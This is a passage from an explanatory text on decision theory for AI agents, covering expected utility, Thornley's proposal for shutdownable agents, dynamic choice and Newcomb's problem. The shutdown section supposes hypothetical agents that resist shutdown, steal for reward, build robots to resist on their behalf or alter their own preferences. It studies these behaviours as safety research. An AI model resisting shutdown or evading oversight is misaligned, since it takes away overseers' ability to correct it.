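Someone who sticks to the usual choices can reply that the table leaves something out. If you choose B and draw ticket 1, you have thrown away a certain million, which is worse than losing a long shot. The trajectory model has room for this because trajectories include the agent's actions. Getting nothing after refusing a sure million can have a lower utility than getting nothing in D, and then both choices maximise expected utility. The trouble is that if any feature of a choice can count as part of its outcome, no choice could ever break the axiom. A defender of this reply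 has to say which features a reasonable agent may care about. (Playing the lottery out in stages raises further problems.)

Objectives with a limit violate independence more clearly. Suppose the delivery firm wants the parcel to arrive as fast as possible, provided the chance of losing it is at most 10 per cent. It ranks any lottery within this limit above any lottery outside it. Taking the bridge has a 20 per cent chance of losing the parcel to ice, so the robot prefers the road. Now suppose the customer tosses the coin, and the robot stays at home on heads. Taking the bridge on tails then has only a 10 per cent overall chance of losing the parcel. This is within the limit and faster than taking the road on tails, so the robot now prefers the bridge.

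Independence forbids this reversal, which is also awkward in practice. Once the coin lands tails, the chance of a loss is back at 20 per cent and the robot no longer prefers to carry out its plan. Objectives of this kind are common in reinforcement learning, where a *constrained Markov decision process* maximises one expected quantity subject to limits on others. Bowling and colleagues see independence as closely connected both to such problems with several objectives and to risk aversion.

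### Strict priorities and continuity

A firm that wants safety to come first could drop continuity instead. Suppose no chance of hitting a pedestrian, however small, is worth any amount of time saved. Continuity requires some mixture of the one-hour delivery and an accident to be as good as the three-hour delivery. No such mixture exists, because the mixture is better than the three-hour delivery if the chance of an accident is zero and worse if the chance is any higher, even one in a billion. Shakerinava and colleagues call this condition Safety First.

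An agent like this still has a kind of utility function. In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying the other three axioms correspond to utilities that are lists of numbers. The agent compares these lists *lexicographically*, like words in a dictionary. The second number matters only if the first numbers are equal. For the robot, the first number could be the chance of avoiding an accident and the second the ordinary expected utility of the delivery. We can add any multiple of the first number to the second without changing the ranking, so the second scale is less constrained than an ordinary utility scale.

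Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theorem to sequences of events by adding an axiom called Memorylessness, which says that a past event doesn't change how the agent ranks possible continuations, unless it makes the agent indifferent between all of them. In one example, an agent gives up a high reward to reduce its risk, but takes it when both directions are equally risky. They also show that the best policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with ordinary rewards, unlike the best policies for constrained objectives.

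Exact ties are rare outside such examples. If one street has an accident risk of 10 in a million and another 11, the robot would take the first even if the detour lasted all day. Most people don't treat even their own lives this way, since they will cross a road to buy a newspaper. Some algorithms allow each objective a little slack for this reason. But if the robot applies slack to one pair of options at a time, it can run into a different problem:

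| | Accidents per million trips | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| High Street | 10 | 3 hours |
| Mill Lane | 18 | 2 hours |
| Canal Road | 26 | 1 hour |

Suppose the robot takes the faster of two streets when their risks differ by at most 10 in a million, and the safer one otherwise. It then prefers Mill Lane to High Street and Canal Road to Mill Lane, but High Street to Canal Road.

### Cycles and transitivity

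Circular preferences expose an agent to a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off. If the robot would pay a cent to exchange each street for the one it prefers, three trades will return it to its original street with three cents less.

Yet people's preferences can contain such cycles. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, give two reasons. A group can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X by majority vote even if every member's preferences are transitive. A single person can also produce a cycle by comparing options on several features and choosing whichever is better on most of them. For example, someone might rank three ways for a robot to walk:

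| | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gait A | best | middle | worst |
| Gait B | worst | best | middle |
| Gait C | middle | worst | best |

B beats A on speed and stability, C beats B on position and stability, and A beats C on position and speed.

To allow for this, Colaço Carr and colleagues assign a number to each pair of outcomes rather than to each outcome. This number, the *preference margin*, is positive if the first outcome is better, and it changes sign if the two are swapped. An ordinary reward function is the special case in which the margin is always the difference between the two outcomes' rewards.

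A cycle has no best gait, so the paper also redefines an optimal policy as one whose average margin against every other policy is zero or more. If each gait above beats its rival by a margin of 1, the optimal policy uses each gait a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors. An expected utility maximiser never needs to randomise, because a lottery can't be worth more than the best option in it. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions on the environment, an optimal policy exists that depends only on the current state. A computer can find it in polynomial time, which puts the problem in the same complexity class as ordinary reinforcement learning with a known environment.

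Averaging margins violates independence as well as transitivity. B beats A by 1, but if we mix each of them with an equal chance of C, there are four equally likely comparisons: B against A (1), B against C (−1), C against A (−1) and C against C (0). The average is −¼, so the mixture containing A wins. This may be acceptable for a group whose votes form a cycle, but it is harder to defend as an ideal for a single agent's preferences.

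### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962, to allow for people who cannot compare some options. Thornley wants to deliberately build artificial agents with gaps in their preferences to solve the *shutdown problem*, the problem of training capable agents that won't resist being switched off. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that, according to existing proofs, agents meeting some seemingly innocent conditions, including completeness, will often have an incentive to cause or prevent their own shutdown.

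The proposal is to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The length of a trajectory is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent that makes paperclips prefers ⟨2, shutdown⟩ to ⟨1, shutdown⟩, but has no preference between either of these and ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the third trajectory the same utility as each of the other two, which have different utilities.

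Agents in the real world choose between lotteries, so Thornley needs to extend POST to lotteries. Two lotteries are *same-length* if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths, even if the probabilities are very different. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Thornley argues that a POST agent will have preferences only between same-length lotteries. For lotteries with no length in common, the lack of preference follows if the agent prefers one lottery to another only when it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second.

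Lotteries that share only some of their lengths take more work. In the table below, each column has a probability of one third, and each cell contains the money an agent makes for its user, followed by the length of the trajectory:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 |
| B | $2, length 1 | $2, length 1 | $5, length 2 |
| C | $1, length 1 | $4, length 2 | $4, length 2 |
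| D | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 |
| E | $5, length 1 | $2, length 2 | $2, length 2 |
| F | $4, length 1 | $4, length 1 | $1, length 2 |

A is better than B in two cases, and the agent has no preference between them in the other. B compares with C in the same way, C with D, and so on down to F, which compares with A in the same way. Preferring the first lottery in every pair would create a cycle, so an agent without cyclic preferences can't have all these preferences, even though each may seem obvious. Thornley assumes that it would be arbitrary to leave cases as clear as these unranked while ranking other lotteries that share only some of their lengths, so the agent ranks no lotteries of this kind.

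This would make the agent useless if such choices were common, but Thornley argues that a competent agent always faces same-length lotteries. If the agent ever gave a length zero probability, conditionalising could never raise that probability, whatever evidence the agent later received. It might then bet everything it had against that length in return for nothing.

The next assumption, which Thornley calls *Neutrality*, is that a POST agent will not give anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths. Suppose an ice-cream shop gives you a free cone, with the flavour decided by the spin of a wheel, and you have no preference between the flavours. If the server offered to bias the wheel towards a flavour of your choice for a dollar, you would surely refuse. In general, Thornley expects a competent agent not to give anything up to shift probability between options if it has no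 preference between them. More exactly, if one of two same-length lotteries is better given some possible length and at least as good given every other, the agent chooses it, whatever the probabilities of the lengths.

Thornley's main example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and can either allow people to shut it down or spend resources on resisting:

| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
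|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent doesn't care which trajectory length it gets, and it allows shutdown because it makes one more paperclip at each length that way. It can do this while knowing that resisting would probably keep it running, so its designers don't have to give it a false belief.

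Refusing to pay the shady character $10 to protect your car was a mistake only because you would rather lose $10 than your windshield. This case is similar, but the POST agent has no preference between two paperclips in a longer trajectory and one in a shorter trajectory.

### What neutrality costs

Neutrality doesn't settle many choices. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option is better if people shut the agent down early, and the second is better if they don't. To settle such cases, Thornley derives a stronger condition called *Neutrality+*. The agent calculates the expected utility of each option given each possible trajectory length, then adds up these values without weighting them by the probabilities of the lengths. Earning $1 now scores 1 + 1 = 2, and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits.

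The addition requires a common unit. The agent satisfies the four axioms within each length, but this gives a separate utility scale for each length, as if each scale belonged to a different agent. Designers would have to match the scales by training the agent to be indifferent between certain lotteries. For example, they could use two lotteries that each give an even chance of a short or a long trajectory, one with an extra dollar in the short trajectory and the other with an extra dollar in the long one. If the agent is indifferent between them, an extra dollar counts equally at both lengths.

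A neutral+ agent acts as if it were certain it couldn't affect when people shut it down. This can make it reckless. Thornley imagines one that can earn $1 for its user by working or $2 by stealing, and a further $100 if it is still running at the next step. Stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1 to 99 per cent. The agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early, although its user can expect about $100 if it works and $3 if it steals. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to care about not stealing.

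Neutrality also doesn't rule out every kind of resistance. An agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the best site, so Thornley recommends having several ways to shut it down. A harder case is one where successful resistance would be evidence of the agent's power. Suppose an agent that resists and survives the first step can expect to make 10 paperclips at the second step instead of 2. If paperclips count equally at both lengths, resisting then scores 0 + 10 = 10 under Neutrality+, against 1 + 3 = 4 for allowing shutdown. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In Thornley's version of the case, this raises its chance of avoiding early shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001. This reply depends on evidence working in this way, which the proof doesn't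 guarantee.

### Training experiments

Thornley and colleagues tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning can produce POST in simple agents. Their agents move around a small grid, collect coins worth 1, 2 or 3, and can press a button that delays shutdown. In the main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button.

The agent plays 64 runs in a row and can't tell them apart. In run *i*, a coin of value *c* earns it a reward of

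λ^(N − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where N is how often the agent has already chosen the current length in this series, *k* is the number of available lengths, *m* is the most the agent could collect at this length, and λ is 0.9. If the agent chose the short run first, the multiplier in the second run is about 0.95 for another short run and 1.05 for a long one. The agent can't deliberately alternate because it doesn't know which run it is in. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can for that length.

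The researchers trained ten agents with this reward and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, for 131,072 runs each. They gave each agent a neutrality score, which is 1 if the agent is equally likely to choose either length and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They also gave each agent a usefulness score, which is the share of available coins it collected, given the length it chose.

| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
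|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| New reward | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button and took the coin worth 3. The other agents pressed it about half the time, then took the coin worth 3 if they had pressed it and the coin worth 2 if they hadn't. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents. In a further test without the division by *m*, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one length offered ten times as much reward as the other.

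These agents stored their policies in a table instead of a neural network. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Cullen and colleagues have since trained deep reinforcement learning agents, which also came close to the best possible scores on both measures, though still in grid worlds. A bigger limitation is that the neutrality score measures how randomly an agent chooses between trajectory lengths, but the safety argument depends on whether the agent will refuse to make sacrifices to change the probabilities of those lengths. Thornley and colleagues plan to test this using grids that involve chance, such as ones where a button only sometimes delays shutdown.

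### Money pumps and resolute choice

Critics of incomplete preferences also use money pumps. Suppose you prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but have no preference between either of them and pistachio. You start with the mint with chips. Someone offers you pistachio for it, and you might accept. They then offer you plain mint for the pistachio, and if you accept again, you end up with something you like less than what you started with. If you decide each trade by tossing a fair coin, this happens with probability one quarter.

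Thornley's reply appeals to *resolute choice*, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in 1990. A resolute agent considers the whole series of offers, adopts a plan that avoids the bad result, and sticks to it. After giving up mint with chips, you would refuse plain mint. One objection is that your choice now depends on the past. Somebody who arrived with pistachio would have the same two options and the same tastes, but could accept plain mint. This seems tolerable in a model where policies already respond to the whole history. It is more worrying that you now act as if you preferred pistachio to plain mint. In a POST agent, the same habit could gradually fill the gaps in its preferences that are supposed to keep it neutral.

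Thornley's argument about same-length lotteries reduces this worry. If a competent agent only chooses between such lotteries, and Neutrality+ ranks them all, the agent's preferences have no gaps among the options it actually faces. The gaps matter in training, where they shape how the agent later treats lotteries.

However, neutral agents also break independence, which has money pumps of its own, and here the same-length argument doesn't help. Suppose an agent will make $2 over the first two steps and is waiting for news. With probability 0.5 the news is bad, and it will make nothing at the third step before people shut it down. If the news is good, it could make $3 at that step, but people will probably shut it down first. The agent can build a robot in advance that will resist on its behalf if the news is good:

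| | Bad news, $2 in total | Good news, early shutdown, $2 | Good news, late shutdown, $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Build | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The early-shutdown trajectory is worth $2 whether or not the agent builds the robot. Building it increases the share of longer trajectories that contain good news, which raises their average value from $2.50 to about $3.33. The agent therefore builds the robot if it is free. But once the good news had arrived, the agent would not pay anything to resist shutdown.

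If the robot costs $1, the agent's score under Neutrality+ is about 1 + 2.33 = 3.33 with the robot and 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 without it, so it doesn't build the robot. Thornley expects people can keep such schemes expensive, and that an agent would choose the cheapest version, which would probably be easy to notice. Thornley expects the same of an agent that tries to change its own preferences to escape money pumps. Thornley accepts both behaviours are real concerns, and these replies rest on predictions about costs that nobody has tested on capable agents.

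## Ranking actions by combining beliefs with utilities

An agent with beliefs and a utility function ranks each action *a* by its expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*τ* | *a*) × U(*τ*)

This is easy to apply to the bridge and the road because the robot makes only one choice. Most agents have more choices to make later. A trajectory includes those later actions, so P(*τ* | *a*) depends on what the agent expects to do after *a*. The agent can't evaluate its first action until it has decided, or at least predicted, what it will do afterwards.

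### Planning from the end

Suppose the robot can read its ice sensor for free before it chooses a route. It still believes with probability 0.8 that the bridge is safe, and the sensor is still right 90 per cent of the time. After the reading, the robot could follow any of four plans:

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Cross whatever the reading | 0.8 |
| Take the road whatever the reading | 0.7 |
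| Cross only after an all-clear | 0.72 × 1 + 0.26 × 0.7 = 0.902 |
| Cross only after a warning | 0.08 × 1 + 0.74 × 0.7 = 0.598 |

Reading the sensor can be worth as much as 0.902 or as little as 0.598, depending on what the robot does next. If the robot knew that a fault would make it cross only after warnings, it would do better to cross without reading the sensor.

*Backward induction* finds the best plan by starting with the last decision. After a warning, the probability of ice is about 0.69, so the robot would take the road, which is worth 0.7, rather than cross, which is worth 0.31. After an all-clear, crossing is worth about 0.97, so the robot would cross. The robot then replaces each later decision with the value of its best option. Reading the sensor becomes a lottery with a 0.26 chance of 0.7 and a 0.74 chance of about 0.97, which has an expected utility of 0.902. Crossing unchecked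 is worth 0.8, so the robot reads the sensor.

With more decisions, the agent repeats this step until it gets back to the present. This saves a lot of work because the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of decision steps, as Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017) note. Suppose a robot makes five two-way choices and receives one of two observations after each. A plan must cover 31 possible sequences of observations, so there are 2³¹ plans, or about two billion. By working backwards, the robot chooses between two actions only 341 times, once for each possible history of actions and observations.

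The number of histories also grows exponentially, so this method is infeasible for long tasks. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) considers agents that cut their decision tree short and subjectively evaluate each branch they have removed. How well such an agent chooses depends on how accurate those evaluations are. The paper connects this approach to Monte Carlo tree search, which many game-playing programs use.

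### The price of information

The sensor raises the robot's expected utility from 0.8 to 0.902, so the robot would give up as much as 0.102 in expected utility for a reading. If each extra hour lowers its utility by 0.15, the average rate between one hour and three, it would wait up to about 40 minutes for the sensor to warm up.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximiser will always seek free evidence that may bear on its decision, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. The agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway, so a free observation can't lower its expected utility. If some possible observation would lead it to a better choice, its expected utility goes up. The theorem assumes that the agent conditionalises, and some philosophers see the result as a reason to conditionalise.

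Information is worth nothing if it can't change the decision. Suppose the robot is initially 99 per cent sure that the bridge is safe. A warning then raises the probability of ice only to about 8 per cent, and the robot crosses anyway. The sensor's value also depends on the robot's utilities. With the original belief of 0.8, the sensor would be worthless if the road had a utility of 0.2, because crossing after a warning would still have an expected utility of 0.31.

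### Keeping to a plan

The robot gains little by planning to take the road after a warning if it will change its mind once the warning comes. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if the plan it judges best at the start is still best by its own later preferences, at every point it might reach.

An expected utility maximiser that conditionalises has this property. Sarin and Wakker (1998) write that an expected utility maximiser "does what he plans". The expected utility of the agent's plan is a sum with one term for each observation. Each term is the probability of the observation times the expected utility, given that observation, of what the agent does next. What the robot does after an all-clear doesn't affect the term for a warning, so the best plan contains the best action for each reading. When a warning arrives, the robot uses the same probability of ice that it used when planning for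 a warning, so it makes the same decision.

An agent that doesn't conditionalise can lose this property. If a warning moved the robot's probability of ice to 0.25 instead of 0.69, the robot would value crossing at 0.75 and cross, although it had planned to take the road.

An agent can also lose it if what it cares about changes over time. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that this happens to agents that always look a fixed number of steps ahead, but not to agents that care about everything up to a fixed end date. For example, an agent might be able to collect a prize once, and the prize might grow by $1 every hour. If the agent only cares about the current hour and the next one, it will plan every hour to collect the prize in the next hour, and so never collect it.

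People have a milder form of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experiments suggesting that people and other animals often prefer a large reward to a smaller, earlier one while both are far off, then switch as the small reward gets close. Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On day 0, $5 due on day 10 is worth 5/11, or about 0.45, and $8 due on day 11 is worth 8/12, or about 0.67. On day 10, the $5 is worth 5 and the $8 is worth 4.

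An agent's tastes can change without making it inconsistent if it accounts for the change beforehand. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) studies agents whose attitudes to risk and time depend on what has happened to them, for example because they have formed a habit. To keep these agents consistent, the paper uses an axiom that if an agent would rank one continuation at least as high as another after every possible next event, it must also rank the first at least as high before it knows which event will occur.

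### Allais preferences in two stages

An agent with Allais preferences finds it harder to keep to a plan. Gilbert and Spanjaard use a version of the Allais paradox with smaller prizes. People usually choose $3,000 for certain over an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but choose a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of $3,000.

Now suppose the player faces the smaller chances in two stages. In the first stage, there is a 75 per cent chance that the game ends and the player gets nothing. If the game continues, the player chooses between $3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Before the game starts, planning to gamble gives a 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 chance of $4,000, and planning to take the $3,000 gives a 0.25 chance of getting it. The player prefers the plan to gamble at this point, but prefers the certain $3,000 if the game continues.

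A *naive* agent chooses the plan it currently likes best and assumes that it will follow it. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and considers only plans that it will actually carry out. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and sticks to it. Suppose the player can pay $1 before the game for a binding promise to gamble:

| | Pays $1 | If the game continues | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
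| Naive | No | Takes the $3,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 |
| Sophisticated | Yes | Has to gamble | 20% chance of $4,000, less $1 |
| Resolute | No | Gambles | 20% chance of $4,000 |

The naive player sees no need for the promise and ends up with the lottery it liked less. The sophisticated player pays the dollar because it knows it would otherwise take the $3,000, and it would rather lose a dollar than the lottery it prefers.

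Ulysses also made a sophisticated choice. He most wanted to remain untied while he heard the sirens and then sail home, but he predicted that if he were untied he would stay on their island, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. A naive Ulysses would have remained untied and relied on his plan to sail home, which he would not have followed.

Sophisticated choice goes back to the economist Robert Strotz, who called it consistent planning. Theorists usually interpret it as a game between several selves of the same person. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, shows that one can instead characterise it by a single person's initial preferences between decision trees.

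However, it seems odd for the player to pay a dollar when only its own later preferences would stop it from gambling. In effect, it pays to choose before learning whether the game will continue. An expected utility maximiser wouldn't pay for this, because it would make the same choice either way.

The resolute player saves the dollar, but in the second stage it takes a gamble that it would refuse if it faced the same options without a first stage. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier defend this kind of behaviour. They argue that a rational agent follows whichever way of deliberating serves its concerns best, even when this leads to an action that doesn't serve them best.

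Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is a hard test for Gauthier and McClennen's view. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You will have the money before it is time to drink, so you gain nothing by drinking. But if you know that you won't drink, you can hardly intend to. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that it is rational to form the intention and then to drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this counts against their view for anyone who finds the conclusion completely counter-intuitive.

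Some theorists use such cases to argue for the independence axiom. *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* investigates how far the axiom follows from principles about behaviour in decision trees, including dynamic consistency, separability and reduction. Separability requires later choices to depend only on what still lies ahead. Reduction requires an agent to treat a series of choices like a single choice between whole plans. The naive player violates dynamic consistency by abandoning its plan, and the resolute player violates separability by letting the past affect its choice. The sophisticated player violates reduction by paying a dollar for a gamble that it could have had for nothing in a single choice. But somebody who finds resolute choice reasonable already rejects separability, so this argument for independence won't convince them.

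### When the news arrives

When the robot learns of the ice matters to it only because it can act on the news. Some people care about the timing itself. Suppose a woman has an even chance of getting a job that starts in June. She could hear the result in April or in June, but either way she can do nothing about it before June. If a trajectory records only whether she gets the job, both cases are the same lottery. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) gives axioms for preferences that distinguish between such cases. No single utility function on the sequence of payoffs can represent these preferences.

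Trajectories can also contain observations, so a letter in April would make a difference to the trajectory. But this doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the employer sends her a card in April that is either red or blue, and she doesn't care about the colour itself:

| | Red, job | Red, no job | Blue, job | Blue, no job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red means she has the job | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
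| Blue means she has the job | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The colour means nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If she likes early news, she doesn't mind which colour means she has the job, but she prefers either code to a card that means nothing. The lottery with the meaningless card is an even mixture of the lotteries with the two codes, so by independence she should be indifferent between all three. She values how much she learns from the card, which depends on the probabilities of all the trajectories together, but a utility function can only assign a value to each trajectory separately.

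Kreps and Porteus evaluate lotteries one stage at a time. In a simple version, the job has a value of 1 and no job has a value of 0. The agent squares the expected value it will have in April, after any news, and averages the squares. If the news comes in April, the expected value will be 1 or 0, and the average of the squares is 0.5. If the news comes in June, the expected value in April is 0.5, and its square is 0.25. This agent therefore prefers early news. With square roots instead of squares, early news would still be worth 0.5, but late news would be worth about 0.71, so the agent would prefer to wait. *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) extended these preferences to strategies in decision problems with a finite number of steps.

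Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) call this a "pure psychic preference" about timing. They distinguish it from wanting to learn one's income early, which can help with planning. Ordinary expected utility already accounts for the usefulness of news, as it does for the ice sensor. It isn't clear that an artificial agent would need the psychic preference, but a model of human choices may have to include it.

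### What "given the action" means

Taking the bridge neither causes ice nor is evidence of it, so the phrase "given the action" has needed little explanation so far. But an action can be evidence of something it doesn't cause, as when an AI agent plays a game against its own copy. The best-known case is *Newcomb's problem*, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

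A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already guessed what the agent will do. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
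| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and let each dollar count as one unit of utility. *Evidential decision theory* uses ordinary conditional probabilities, so the agent's choice affects how likely it thinks the million is:

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

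An evidential agent therefore takes one box. The predictor only needs an accuracy of just over 50.05 per cent, because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

*Causal decision theory* only counts what the action might bring about. The prediction is in the past, so the agent uses the same probability of a full box for both choices. If this probability is 0.5, the values are:

- one box: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000
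- both boxes: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

With any other probability, both values change by the same amount, so taking both boxes is always worth 1,000 more.

In general, let *s* be a fact that the agent doesn't know and can't affect, such as whether the box is full, and let U(*a*, *s*) be the expected utility of action *a* if *s* is the case. The two theories then use different weights:

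Evidential: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*a*, *s*)

Causal: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. At this accuracy, they get $990,000 on average, while those who take both get $11,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists reply that the problem is unusual in rewarding irrationality. Someone who takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty would have got nothing by taking only that one.

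Causal theorists recommend taking both boxes because doing so is better whatever the opaque box contains. A friend who could see inside it would always tell you to take both. The same reasoning failed for the parked car because paying the $10 made a smashed windshield less likely, whereas in Newcomb's problem the choice can't change what is in the box. A defender of taking one box can reply that the friend's advice relies on information you don't have, and that your own choice is some of your best evidence about what the box contains.

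Some causal theorists agree with their opponents that a rational person would prepare for the problem by developing a disposition to take one box, but they still consider the act itself irrational. This resembles the dispute about whether to drink the toxin. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of philosophers with 931 responses, in which 31.4 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent taking one. Horwich, in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that our intuitions about familiar decisions can't settle the question.

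### Petting the kitten

Another example seems to favour causal decision theory. Everitt and colleagues imagine a parasite that makes people sick and also attracts them to cats. Half of all people have it. Of these, 80 per cent would pet a kitten, compared with 20 per cent of healthy people. Petting a kitten is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10. Somebody hands you a kitten:

| | Evidential value | Causal value |
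|---|---|---|
| Pet | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 |
| Don't pet | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5 |

The evidential agent refuses to pet the kitten because petting would be a bad sign. This looks like a mistake, since refusing doesn't make anyone healthier.

Everitt and colleagues think a decision theory should be judged by whether the agent wins, meaning it gets the most utility. In their view, winning means taking one box and petting the kitten, so neither theory is fully satisfactory. However, people who pet kittens get −7 on average in this example, and people who don't get −2. If we compare people by what they did, as the argument for taking one box does, the evidential agent wins here too.

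Petting wins only if we compare ways of making decisions. Teaching someone to pet kittens won't give them the parasite, but teaching someone to take one box will change what a good predictor expects of them. *Logical decision theories* take this approach, which *Newcomb's Problem*, an article on the Alignment Forum, describes as deciding as though you were choosing the output of your own decision algorithm. That output affects both the prediction and the choice, so the agent takes one box. Everitt and colleagues observed in 2015 that two theories of this general kind still lacked an explicit formal definition.

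### Newcomb's problem over several steps

Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to sequences of decisions by embedded agents, which also predict their own actions. Such an agent must assign each action a positive probability, because it can't condition on an action it is certain not to take.

After a history *h*, the agent predicts the next observation from its beliefs about the hidden fact *s*. Past actions count as evidence about *s* under both theories, but there are different ways to treat future ones:

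| | Probability of the hidden fact |
|---|---|
| Causal | P(*s* \| *h*) |
| Action-evidential | P(*s* \| *h*, next action) |
| Policy-evidential | P(*s* \| *h*, next action and all later actions under the policy) |

Evidential decision theory therefore has two natural extensions, and causal decision theory has only one. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal agent makes the same predictions whether it considers its next action or its whole policy, because it never treats its future actions as evidence.

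The two evidential agents can disagree. Suppose a doctor can find and remove the parasite for a fee of 4. An agent that doesn't see the doctor will certainly meet a kitten if it is healthy, but has only a 20 per cent chance of meeting one if it is infected. Neither evidential agent would pet the kitten. The action-evidential agent values staying away from the doctor at about −4.3, so it pays the fee, as does the causal agent. Even before meeting a kitten, the policy-evidential agent treats the fact that it wouldn't pet one as evidence that it is healthy. This lowers its probability of having the parasite from 50 to about 35 per cent, so it values staying away at about −3.5 and doesn't see the doctor.

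In a variation on Newcomb's problem, the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing. Once it knows what the box contains, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so even an evidential agent takes both boxes. For the action-evidential agent, looking is worth $501,000 and not looking is worth $990,000, so it would pay up to $489,000 to avoid a free look. The policy-evidential agent also refuses to look. It would like to look and then take one box, but this plan isn't dynamically consistent, because the agent would take both boxes after seeing the million.

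This behaviour conflicts with Good's claim that free evidence is always worth having. His argument compares plans while keeping the probabilities of the underlying facts fixed, as a causal agent does, but for an evidential agent those probabilities can change with the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2024 proof by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information.

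Suppose that, before the prediction, the causal agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. With the contract, taking one box is better by $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains, so the predictor will expect the agent to take one. The causal agent signs because it values signing at 700,000 and refusing at 501,000. Both evidential agents refuse and expect 990,000. Like the sophisticated player with Allais preferences, the causal agent pays to constrain its own later choice, while other agents make the same choice without paying.

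Causal decision theory also requires beliefs about more than the probabilities of trajectories. Everitt and colleagues show that two models of the environment can give every action and observation the same probabilities but lead a causal agent to act differently. The agent takes both boxes if the model treats the contents of the opaque box as a hidden fact, but takes one box if the model treats them as a chance event after the choice, with the same probabilities. An evidential agent makes the same choice under both models. Everitt and colleagues regard it as an open question how a modeller should generally decide which uncertainties to treat as hidden facts.

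## Deriving beliefs and utilities from choices: the representation theorems

So far we have assumed that the delivery robot assigns probability 0.8 to the bridge being safe. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't derive this probability, because it starts with lotteries whose probabilities are already known. It is a *representation theorem*, a proof that a utility function can describe any preferences that satisfy certain axioms. Stronger representation theorems also derive the probabilities, so an agent's preferences determine both its beliefs and its utilities.

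### Savage: beliefs from bets

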